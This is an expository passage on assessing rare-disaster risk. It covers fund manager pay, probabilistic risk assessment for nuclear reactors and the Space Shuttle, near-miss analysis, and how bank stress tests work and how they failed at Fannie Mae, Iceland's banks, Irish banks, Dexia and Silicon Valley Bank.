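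A fixed delay helps less when disasters are rare. Suppose a bank holds each bonus for five years and cancels it if the trader has a disaster in that time. A trader who takes the insurance seller's gamble every month has a 54.7% chance of keeping each bonus. The delay cuts his expected bonus almost in half, but he still profits from a strategy that loses the bank money on average. Clawing back bonuses already paid would reduce his gain further, although the bank might struggle to recover money he has spent.

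Foster and Young conclude that neither delaying pay nor clawing it back will stop managers from gaming the system unless investors can also see their positions and strategies. This doesn't directly contradict Makarov and Plantin, because the two models address different problems. Foster and Young look for a contract that keeps unskilled managers out, and they assume the mimic can walk away after a collapse. Makarov and Plantin look for one that stops a manager with future pay to lose from gambling, and they assume that time will reveal her skill. That assumption is hard to meet when disasters are rare, since it takes 24 years of clean months to become fairly sure that a firm is not the insurance seller.

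### Disclosure of positions

Disclosure could shorten that wait. Foster and Young also see it as the way for skilled managers to set themselves apart, by giving investors more information about their strategies and precise, verifiable information about their risks.

Investors need more than a list of positions on one date, because the mimic needs to hold his options for only a day in each reporting period, and Lo's second imaginary fund has no options to disclose. They would also need to know what the manager did between reporting dates and how he would trade after a loss, which they could check by asking what the fund would lose in specified scenarios. Structured Alpha's managers answered that question with altered figures, so someone independent has to do the calculation. A skilled manager may reasonably object that rivals would copy her trades if she published them, but she could show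 them in confidence to an auditor, who would tell investors only how much they could lose.

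## Calculating the risk of accidents that have not happened

Since the 1970s, engineers have studied nuclear reactors using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of the smaller failures that would cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An independent expert who works out what a fund could lose in a crash is doing the same kind of analysis.

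The method is useful because the parts of a system fail much more often than the whole. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show that a reactor melts down less than once in 100,000 years. The world's reactors had run for only about 15,000 years in total by the end of 2012. But if a backup generator fails to start one time in 100, a thousand test starts give a fair estimate of its failure rate.

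### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, splitting wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the smaller faults that could produce it. Analysts use fault trees to estimate the probabilities in the event tree.

In an invented example, a reactor needs electricity to cool its core, and the outside supply fails once every ten years on average. There are two backup generators, and either one is enough. The event tree has three possible endings:

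1. The first generator starts, and the core is safe.
2. The first generator fails but the second starts, and the core is safe.
3. Both generators fail, and the core melts.

The fault tree for each generator contains three faults. The engine may not start (0.5%), fuel may not reach it (0.3%), or workers may have left it switched off after maintenance (0.2%). Any one of these is enough, so the probabilities add up to about 1%. The core melts only if both generators fail. If their failures are independent, the yearly probability is

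0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is one meltdown in 100,000 years. But suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a delivery of bad fuel. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, and each generator's separate faults have a probability of 0.009. The chance that both fail is about

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

| | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
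|---|---|---|
| Chance that both generators fail when needed | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Meltdowns with two generators | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 9,250 years |
| Meltdowns with three generators | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 10,000 years |

The shared cause accounts for about 93% of the meltdown risk. Adding a third generator that uses the same fuel would barely reduce that risk, but giving one of the two existing generators a separate fuel supply would remove most of it.

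If 100 such reactors ran for ten years, they would probably have no meltdown whether or not the shared cause existed. The chance of no meltdown would be 90% with it and 99% without it. But if each plant tested both generators together every month, the 12,000 tests over those ten years should include about 13 double failures with the shared cause and about one without it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

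The first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975, which the US Atomic Energy Commission began. It estimated the risk of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, no regulatory report had met a more hostile reception. Critics objected to its incomplete data, flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks.

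In 1977 the NRC asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. According to the NRC, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary for ignoring the uncertainty in the estimates. The NRC partly rejected the study in early 1979 and told its staff to use PRA with caution.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The study regained much of its credibility because it had identified small leaks of cooling water and mistakes by operators as important causes of accidents, and both contributed to this one. But it had not accounted for inadequate control room instruments when it calculated how likely the emergency cooling was to fail. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, identifies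 those instruments as the main reason the accident led to a meltdown.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared the study's estimate with later experience. By the end of 2012 there had been three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. If the estimate were correct, the chance of three or more accidents in that many reactor-years would be about 4%. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American reactors, Chernobyl's design was very different, and Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident although three reactors melted there.

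They classify only Fukushima as an accident caused by a risk that analysts had already recognized, which makes the rate of accidents from recognized risks about 1 in 15,000, close to the study's figure. This is weak support for the study because a single accident is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 600,000. The rate also excludes meltdowns from causes that analysts had not anticipated, which matter to a plant's neighbors too.

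### The Space Shuttle

NASA had flown the Space Shuttle successfully 24 times when Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

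The 24 successes did not show who was right, because they had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and nearly a 100% chance if the managers were. Other rockets provided better evidence. Out of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials objected that, unlike those rockets, the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

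The Shuttle flew 135 times in all. In 2003 NASA lost a second orbiter, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing during launch. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

Formal estimates varied almost as much as the informal ones. Benjamin and colleagues list these:

| Year | Estimated chance of losing the crew | Method |
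|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgment |
| 1983 | about 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | PRA of some systems |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but without combining the parts |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRA, after Columbia |

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the full model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. The risk on the first flight was 1 in 12. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had revealed the main dangers. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this raised the total risk by about 80%.

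The figures for the early flights may be too high because they were calculated in hindsight. At a constant risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is only about 12%, so either NASA was lucky or the true risk was somewhat lower.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed probabilistic risk assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50 or 60, only a fifth of the recalculated value. That would still have been far more accurate than the managers' figure.

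### Near-misses

Challenger broke apart because hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. A chart of close calls in the *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, including each of the last ten.

NASA officials were reassured by those flights. On one of them, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

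In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near-miss in which only luck prevented failure. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one who failed. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment, with 692 people instead of 20, and found that people rate the same decision more favorably when it turns out well.

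In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants, but not others, about earlier near-misses. Those who were told made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. This weakens one possible defense of their choices, that each escape is real evidence of safety and should lower people's estimate of the risk.

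*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people take more risk after a near-miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Analysts can use near-misses as evidence by counting each one as a fraction of an accident, equal to the probability that it would have ended in disaster. Suppose each of the 14 Shuttle flights with sealing problems had a 5% chance of disaster. Together they would count as 0.7 expected accidents in 24 flights, or a risk of about 1 in 34 per flight. The 5% is invented, but even at 1%, the risk would be about 1 in 170 per flight, nearly 600 times what the managers believed.

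The NRC set up a program to do this for reactors in 1979, in response to the Lewis committee's report. Its staff study the problems that plants report and calculate the probability that further failures would have damaged the core. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The staff screened out 141 of the 165 reports that plants filed in 2024 and analyzed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). According to an earlier NRC report, there were 138 precursors over a decade, and the last significant one was in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

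These fractions depend on the risk model. In the generator example, suppose the outside power and the first generator both fail, but the second generator starts. This counts as 0.01 of an accident in a model with independent failures, but about 0.11 in a model with the shared cause. However, if double failures keep happening more often than the model predicts, analysts have a reason to correct it before an accident. The NRC lists partial validation of its risk assessments among the program's aims.

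Counting near-misses also requires people to report them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen and colleagues' study of two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. Staff were less likely to report near-misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. The count can therefore fall because a system has become safer or because its managers are paying less attention to safety.

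### Missing scenarios, shared causes and pressure

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) includes only the accidents that its analysts think of. Benjamin and colleagues looked for the effect of such omissions in rocket launch records. Across launch systems introduced since 1957, about 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. They attribute most of the higher early failure rate to dangers that engineers had missed or underestimated and then fixed after each failure.

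Benjamin and colleagues correct the calculated risk by adding a margin to it. In the 2014 version of their paper, they suggest a margin about equal to the calculated risk for a new system that uses proven technology and faces little time pressure. For a system with new technology, a tight schedule and managers who value cost or speed as highly as safety, the margin is about four times the calculated risk, so a calculated risk of 1 in 500 would become 1 in 100. For the most rushed projects, the margin can reach nine times the calculated risk.

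Using these numbers is better than assuming that nothing is missing, but they come from only a few programs. The factor of four comes largely from the Shuttle, so the Shuttle's history can't also be used to test it.

Many practitioners say that PRA is most useful for ranking dangers, even when the total risk is uncertain. Hamlin stresses finding the main sources of risk so that engineers can work on those first. But a ranking can be wrong for the same reason as a total. If a PRA before Challenger's last flight would have found only a fifth of the risk, it would have missed most of the danger from the two causes that later destroyed Shuttles. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the Shuttle, but they had underestimated how likely these failures were.

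The *Reactor Safety Study* already had an appendix on common mode failures, which are failures with a shared cause. An estimate that wrongly assumes independent failures is easier to correct when the shared cause shows up in ordinary tests, as bad fuel would. Floods and earthquakes are harder to account for, because generators that all start in monthly tests in good weather may still fail together in a flood. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the backup power for several reactors. Engineers can reduce the danger, even without knowing its exact probability, by using different kinds of equipment and keeping them in separate places.

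People who want a system to pass can also influence the numbers that go into the calculation. Feynman's example was the turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed a part to run for only half as long as two test samples had run without failure. After cracks appeared in blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no safety factor. In later tests, cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds. NASA could still say that no blade had failed, because it now counted only a complete break as a failure, while aviation regulators counted any crack.

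Outside reviewers can catch such changes if they see the original rules and the raw test results. They can also compare the final figure with the record of similar machines, as Feynman did with the 2,900 rocket flights. The Lewis committee's criticism of the *Reactor Safety Study* shows that reviewers can find serious errors in a risk assessment before an accident happens.

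## How supervisory stress tests of banks work

In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor, a public authority that oversees banks, describes a severe recession in detail and works out how much each bank would lose in it. Unlike a nuclear risk assessment, which has to estimate how likely each accident is, the test does not estimate how likely the recession is.

### Capital and the capital ratio

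A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors and other lenders lose money only after it runs out.

The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. Roughly, US government bonds get a weight of zero, sound home mortgages 50%, and most loans to companies 100%. The main US ratio uses common equity tier 1 capital, which is mostly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. The minimum for this ratio is 4.5%.

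The assets below belong to an invented bank, far smaller than any the Federal Reserve tests. The loss rates are the average for each type of loan in the 2026 US test, as published in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*.

| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | – | – |
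| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0 |
| Business loans | 300 | 100% | 300 | 9.0% | 27.0 |
| Commercial property loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8.8% | 8.8 |
| Credit card loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 17.1% | 17.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 700 | | 58.9 |

The bank owes $916 million, so its capital is $84 million and its capital ratio is 84/700, or 12.0%.

### One test from start to finish

The supervisor first writes a scenario. In the 2026 US scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, and the economy shrinks by 4.6%. House prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The interest rate on three-month government debt drops to 0.1%.

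Models then turn the scenario into losses. As the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, it runs its own models on data that the banks supply. A common way to calculate the loss on a group of loans is

loss = share of borrowers who default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

If 19% of credit card borrowers default and a bank loses 90% of what they owe, it loses 17.1% of its card loans. Other models project the bank's income from interest and fees, minus its running costs. In the test, the ten US banks with the largest trading, processing or custody businesses also face a sudden market shock, the failure of a major trading partner, or both.

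The next step is to track capital over nine quarters. Suppose the invented bank earns $4 million a quarter before loan losses, and the losses are heaviest in the first year and a half. For simplicity, the example ignores taxes, dividends and changes in bond prices, and rounds total loan losses to $59 million. Risk-weighted assets stay at $700 million because the Federal Reserve also assumes that a bank's assets stay about the same.

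| Quarter | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses ($ million) | – | 5 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Capital ($ million) | 84 | 83 | 79 | 72 | 65 | 60 | 58 | 58 | 59 | 61 |
| Capital ratio | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.7% |

The lowest ratio, 8.3%, is the result that counts, because a bank that runs out of capital in the sixth quarter may fail before it can recover in the ninth. This bank stays well above the 4.5% minimum.

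In the United States, the result also sets a "stress capital buffer", which the bank must hold on top of the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the ratio plus a year of planned dividends, and it can't be less than 2.5%. The invented bank's ratio falls by 3.7 percentage points. If it plans to pay $7 million in dividends, or 1% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 4.7% and its total requirement is 9.2%. A bank that started with exactly 9.2% could pay those dividends, go through the recession and still have the 4.5% minimum at its lowest point.

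The largest global banks must hold additional capital to meet a surcharge. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, a bank that falls short of its capital requirement faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses.

### The 2009 test

The first US supervisory stress test was the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), which began on February 25, 2009, when many investors doubted that the big banks would survive. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later became a Federal Reserve governor, calls it an ad hoc measure to restore confidence. All 19 US bank groups with more than $100 billion in assets had to take part.

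The supervisors used two scenarios. Investment Executive describes one as the consensus of private forecasters and the other as a recession worse than most people expected. The banks estimated their own losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under each scenario, and supervisors adjusted these estimates after comparing them with their own benchmarks. Even in the worse scenario, a bank needed enough capital to finish 2010 with a ratio of at least 4% on the strictest measure of capital and 6% on a broader one. The current US test uses the lowest ratio during the test period instead of the ratio at the end.

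Bank examinations are normally confidential, but the supervisors published their method in April and each bank's results in May. They projected losses of about $600 billion over the two years and told ten banks to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. The Federal Reserve (2009) describes a companion Treasury program that offered banks capital until they could raise it privately. Without that offer, publishing the names of banks that were short of capital could have started a run on them.

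The tests became annual in 2011. For several years a bank could fail the test, because the Federal Reserve could reject its plan for dividends and share buybacks. The stress capital buffer largely replaced that system in 2020. Newspapers now report that a bank has passed if its capital ratio stayed above the minimum throughout the scenario. Some of the smaller banks take part only every other year, so the test covered 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

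### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, banks run most of the models themselves. The European Banking Authority coordinates the test, usually every two years, and sets the scenario and a detailed common method. Supervisors challenge figures that look too favorable. A bank's own models can use details that a supervisor's model would miss, but the bank has an incentive to project small losses. The authority has recently begun to replace some of the banks' income forecasts with centrally calculated ones.

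The European test has had no pass mark since 2016. Instead, supervisors use the results when they decide how much extra capital to ask each bank to hold.

The Bank of England also has banks run their own models in its full tests, but it checks the results against other models and decides the final figures itself. It compares each bank's lowest ratio with a threshold, the hurdle rate, and normally expects a bank that falls below it to strengthen its capital. The Co-operative Bank failed the test in this sense in 2014, when the projected losses more than wiped out its capital.

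### The 2026 results

All 32 US banks tested stayed above the minimum capital ratio in the results published on June 24, 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the banks would lose a total of $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. Loans accounted for $625 billion of the losses, including $203 billion on credit cards.

The fall in capital was small because the models also projected $719 billion of income before losses. After losses and a further $10 billion set aside against future loan losses, the banks had a projected combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion over the nine quarters. Their capital ratio still fell during the first year because losses came sooner than the income to cover them. It was lowest in the fourth quarter and recovered to 12.7% by the end.

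The result therefore depends as much on the income forecast as on the loss forecast. If income were 20% lower, the banks would have about $144 billion less before tax by the end of the nine quarters. That is 1.1% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with a projected fall of 1.6 points at the worst moment.

Individual banks' results also varied widely around the combined figures, and 17 of the 32 banks lost money over the period. First Citizens had the lowest ratio, falling from 11.2% to 6.7%, because its projected loan provisions were more than twice its income. The ratio at Charles Schwab, which makes relatively safe loans, never fell below its starting level of 30.4%.

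In *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, Campbell (2026) reports that the combined fall was the smallest since the 2020 reform. This doesn't mean that the banks had become safer, since the Federal Reserve (2026) projected larger loan losses than the year before, partly because banks were lending more. Higher interest income more than made up for the increase in losses. Interest income was higher because banks had earned more in 2025, which raised the models' forecasts of what they would earn in a recession, and because interest rates fell less in the new scenario.

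The results did not change any bank's capital requirement because the Federal Reserve had voted in February 2026 to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it planned to use models revised after public comment. Barr dissented because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' latest risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026).

### The September 2026 rules

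On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 for new stress test rules. The Fed will ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models, and it will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, averaging starts in 2028 and applies to banks that take the test in consecutive years. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Federal Reserve expects the rules to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, without materially changing their overall level.

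Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a bank's results in three successive years are a, b and c, its two-year average changes from (a + b)/2 to (b + c)/2, a change of (c − a)/2. This is half the difference between two single results, so if results vary independently from year to year, averaging halves the typical change.

The drawback of averaging is that it delays changes in the buffer. If the invented bank took on riskier loans and its projected fall rose from 3.7 to 5.7 points, its buffer would reflect only half of the increase in the first year. The buffer would also take longer to shrink when results improve. *Risk.net* calculated in *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks* that averaging would have raised the projected fall in capital for 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026, because their 2025 results were worse than their 2026 results.

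Barr cast the only vote against the rules. He warned that they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' ability to withstand a crisis. He had opposed the 2025 proposals partly because he thought publishing the models would help banks game them.

### What a test adds to a record of profits

A stress test can estimate a loss that has never appeared in a bank's results. The insurance seller and the profitable version with a rare loss of 50 have identical clean records. But if each has capital of 100, a test that specifies the disaster would show the first failing and the second with 50 left.

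The test would give the same result whether the disaster had a 1% or a 0.1% chance of happening, so it can't show whether a strategy makes money on average.

The models that project losses also rely partly on how borrowers behaved in the past. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, so the data include at least one comparable recession. Unemployment went higher in 2020, but government support kept many borrowers from defaulting. The models would have to extrapolate to project losses in a worse recession without such support.

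A stress test can't show a loss that occurs only in a scenario it doesn't include. Interest rates fell in both the 2025 and 2026 US scenarios, and falling rates raise the value of existing bonds. Suppose the invented bank's $100 million of government bonds pay 4.1% a year and have ten years left to run. In the 2026 scenario, the ten-year interest rate falls from 4.1% to 2.3%, which would raise the bonds' market value by about $16 million. If the rate instead rose by three percentage points, which neither scenario included, the bonds would lose about $21 million, a quarter of the bank's capital.

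## How well bank stress tests have worked

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after rising interest rates caused the kind of loss that a stress test with falling rates does not measure. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while rates were low. The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate by about 4.5 percentage points in a year. By the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its total equity was only about $16 billion. On March 8 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day.

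The bank had never taken the supervisory test. It was large enough by 2021, but the rules didn't require it to take part until 2024. An earlier test would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the 2022 scenario assumed falling long-term rates. Even a scenario with rising rates might not have revealed much, because a bank of that size could leave losses on unsold bonds out of its capital ratio, and the test doesn't include a run by depositors.

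The other well-known failures involved institutions that had recently passed.

| Institution | Verdict | What followed | Why the test gave no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Passed every quarter from late 2002 to June 2008 | Government takeover in September 2008 | Outdated model, mild scenario, political pressure |
| Iceland's largest banks | Passed on figures for June 2008 | Collapse in October 2008 | No run in the test |
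| Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland | Passed in July 2010 | Waiting for bailouts by November 2010 | Low loss estimates, no run |
| Dexia | Passed in July 2011 | Rescue in October 2011 | No government default, no run |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Not tested | Failure in March 2023 | Left out of the test; scenarios with falling rates; no run |

### An outdated model

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of US home loans. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to set their capital requirements with a stress test. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus a 30% margin. When the test took effect in 2002, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors wrote that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies met it for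 24 quarters in a row. The government then took them over and eventually put in $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and OFHEO*, rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate loans, which made up about three-quarters of the two companies' business. To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, they gave the model the house prices and interest rates that followed. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

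OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the same model every quarter would have cut its errors during the housing crash by about half.

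Frame and colleagues then calculated when each version of the model would have shown that the companies needed more capital for their guarantees than the legal minimum of 0.45% of the loans.

| Version of the model | First quarter above the minimum | Projected loss at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
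| Re-estimated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The scenario was also too mild. House prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell by 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in the real crash. With the real path of prices, the best version of the model projects a loss of 0.67% as early as the third quarter of 2006. Few people at the time expected such a crash, and Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for missing it. But they criticize the scenario's initial rise in prices, because loans are most likely to default in their first few years.

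Even the improved versions, like the original, count only the loans the companies already had. This is a serious flaw, because more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative.

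An earlier warning would not have guaranteed a good outcome. The companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital quickly or cut their lending, which could have made the crash worse.

### Runs and defaults outside the test

Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority tested the country's four largest banks using their figures for the end of June 2008. It assumed simultaneous losses on shares, bonds and bad loans, along with a fall in the Icelandic krona. According to Euromoney's *Iceland's financial supervisory authority*, the assumed fall in the krona was 20%, and the loan losses matched the worst years on record. All four banks kept their capital ratios above 8%, and the agency's director called the ratios "solid". On August 19 the International Monetary Fund also wrote that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient".

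About seven weeks later, nearly nine-tenths of the banking system collapsed, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Financial Stability*. Three of the four banks failed within days, and the fourth followed in March 2009.

The Special Investigation Commission's official inquiry, *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010), found that the three big banks' assets had reached nine times Iceland's yearly output by the end of 2007. Their foreign deposits were eight times as large as the central bank's reserves of foreign currency. Nobody in Iceland could repay the foreign depositors if they all withdrew their money, a risk that a test of the value of the banks' assets could not reveal.

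The inquiry also describes how the banks kept passing. When the krona weakens, a bank's foreign loans and debts rise in krona value but its capital does not, so its capital ratio falls. The central bank let the banks hold extra foreign assets to offset this. Suppose a bank has foreign loans worth 90, Icelandic loans worth 10 and foreign debts of 90, so its capital is 10 and its ratio is 10%. If the krona loses 20%, foreign currency gains 25% against it. The loans are then worth 122.5, the debts are 112.5, and the ratio falls to 8.2%. If all 100 of the loans were foreign, the capital would rise to 12.5 and the ratio would stay at 10%. The bank would do better in the test without starting with more capital, and it would be just as exposed to a run. The Special Investigation Commission concluded that refusing the exemption would have forced the banks to hold more capital and slowed their growth.

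On July 23, 2010, European supervisors published the results of a test meant to show whether banks could absorb losses on loans, in markets and on government debt (CEBS, *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise*, 2010). Seven of 91 banks failed. Their combined shortfall was €3.5 billion, though analysts had expected as much as €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. Bank of Ireland (2010) reported a capital ratio of 7.1% in the worst scenario, which left it €933 million above the 6% threshold. Allied Irish Banks was €352 million above the threshold. Both banks' shares rose, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*.

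By November 29, both banks were waiting for bailouts from the European Union and the IMF (Mail & Guardian, *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test*, 2010). Ireland's central bank ran its own test in March 2011, which went much further, according to The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved*. The central bank told Allied Irish Banks to raise €13.3 billion. Part of the difference from the European result came from a stricter standard and eight more months of bad news, but the central bank had also hired outside specialists to estimate the losses on the banks' property loans. The European test had left out Anglo Irish Bank, which the government had nationalized in 2009 and whose rescue cost about €30 billion.

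The next European test was supposed to be tougher. Eight of 90 banks failed in July 2011, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion (Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible*). The capital ratio of the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia fell only from 12.1% to 10.4%, against a benchmark of 5%, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011). Only eight banks finished with a higher ratio.

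Dexia funded long-term bonds with short-term loans, and its lenders lent it less that autumn as fears about euro-area governments grew. In October Belgium paid €4 billion for the bank's Belgian arm and gave guarantees. FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* points out that the test did not include a default within the euro area. The European Commission defended the test by saying that conditions had changed since July (Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011)). That is a weak defense, since a stress test is meant to find out what happens if conditions get worse.

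Governments may prefer not to test for their own default, and politics can make tests less severe in other ways. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Their regulator, OFHEO, depended on Congress for funding, and its initial 2005 budget withheld funds until the government replaced its director, who was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test left out some risky banks and did not set a minimum severity for every country. EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble* reports that the simulated shocks were milder than those of 2008. Neven Mates, the auditor responsible, noted that representatives of national supervisors make the key decisions at the European Banking Authority. Those supervisors may be reluctant to make their own country's banks look weak.

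### The 2009 test and the pandemic

The US test of 2009 is the clearest success. By November, nine of the ten banks that needed more capital had raised it by selling shares, exchanging other securities for shares, or selling businesses. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, took money from the Treasury. Many critics had called the worse of the two scenarios too mild. They were right about unemployment in 2009, which averaged 9.3%, above the scenario's 8.9%. But in 2010 it averaged 9.6%, below the scenario's 10.3%.

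Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, cite a study by Stavros Peristiani and colleagues, who found that investors learned a lot from the results about the banks that needed capital, but not about those that passed. However, the effect of the test is hard to separate from that of the Treasury's offer of capital. Glasserman and Zhenyu Wang found that bank shares responded to the terms of that offer, and more strongly where it was worth more.

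Large US banks lost far less during the pandemic than the Federal Reserve had projected they could. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, well above the peak in any earlier test. In June the Fed projected that large banks could lose $560 billion to $700 billion on loans, which would lower their combined capital ratio from 12.0% to between 9.5% and 7.7%. No large US bank failed, and the combined ratio was higher at the end of the year than at the start.

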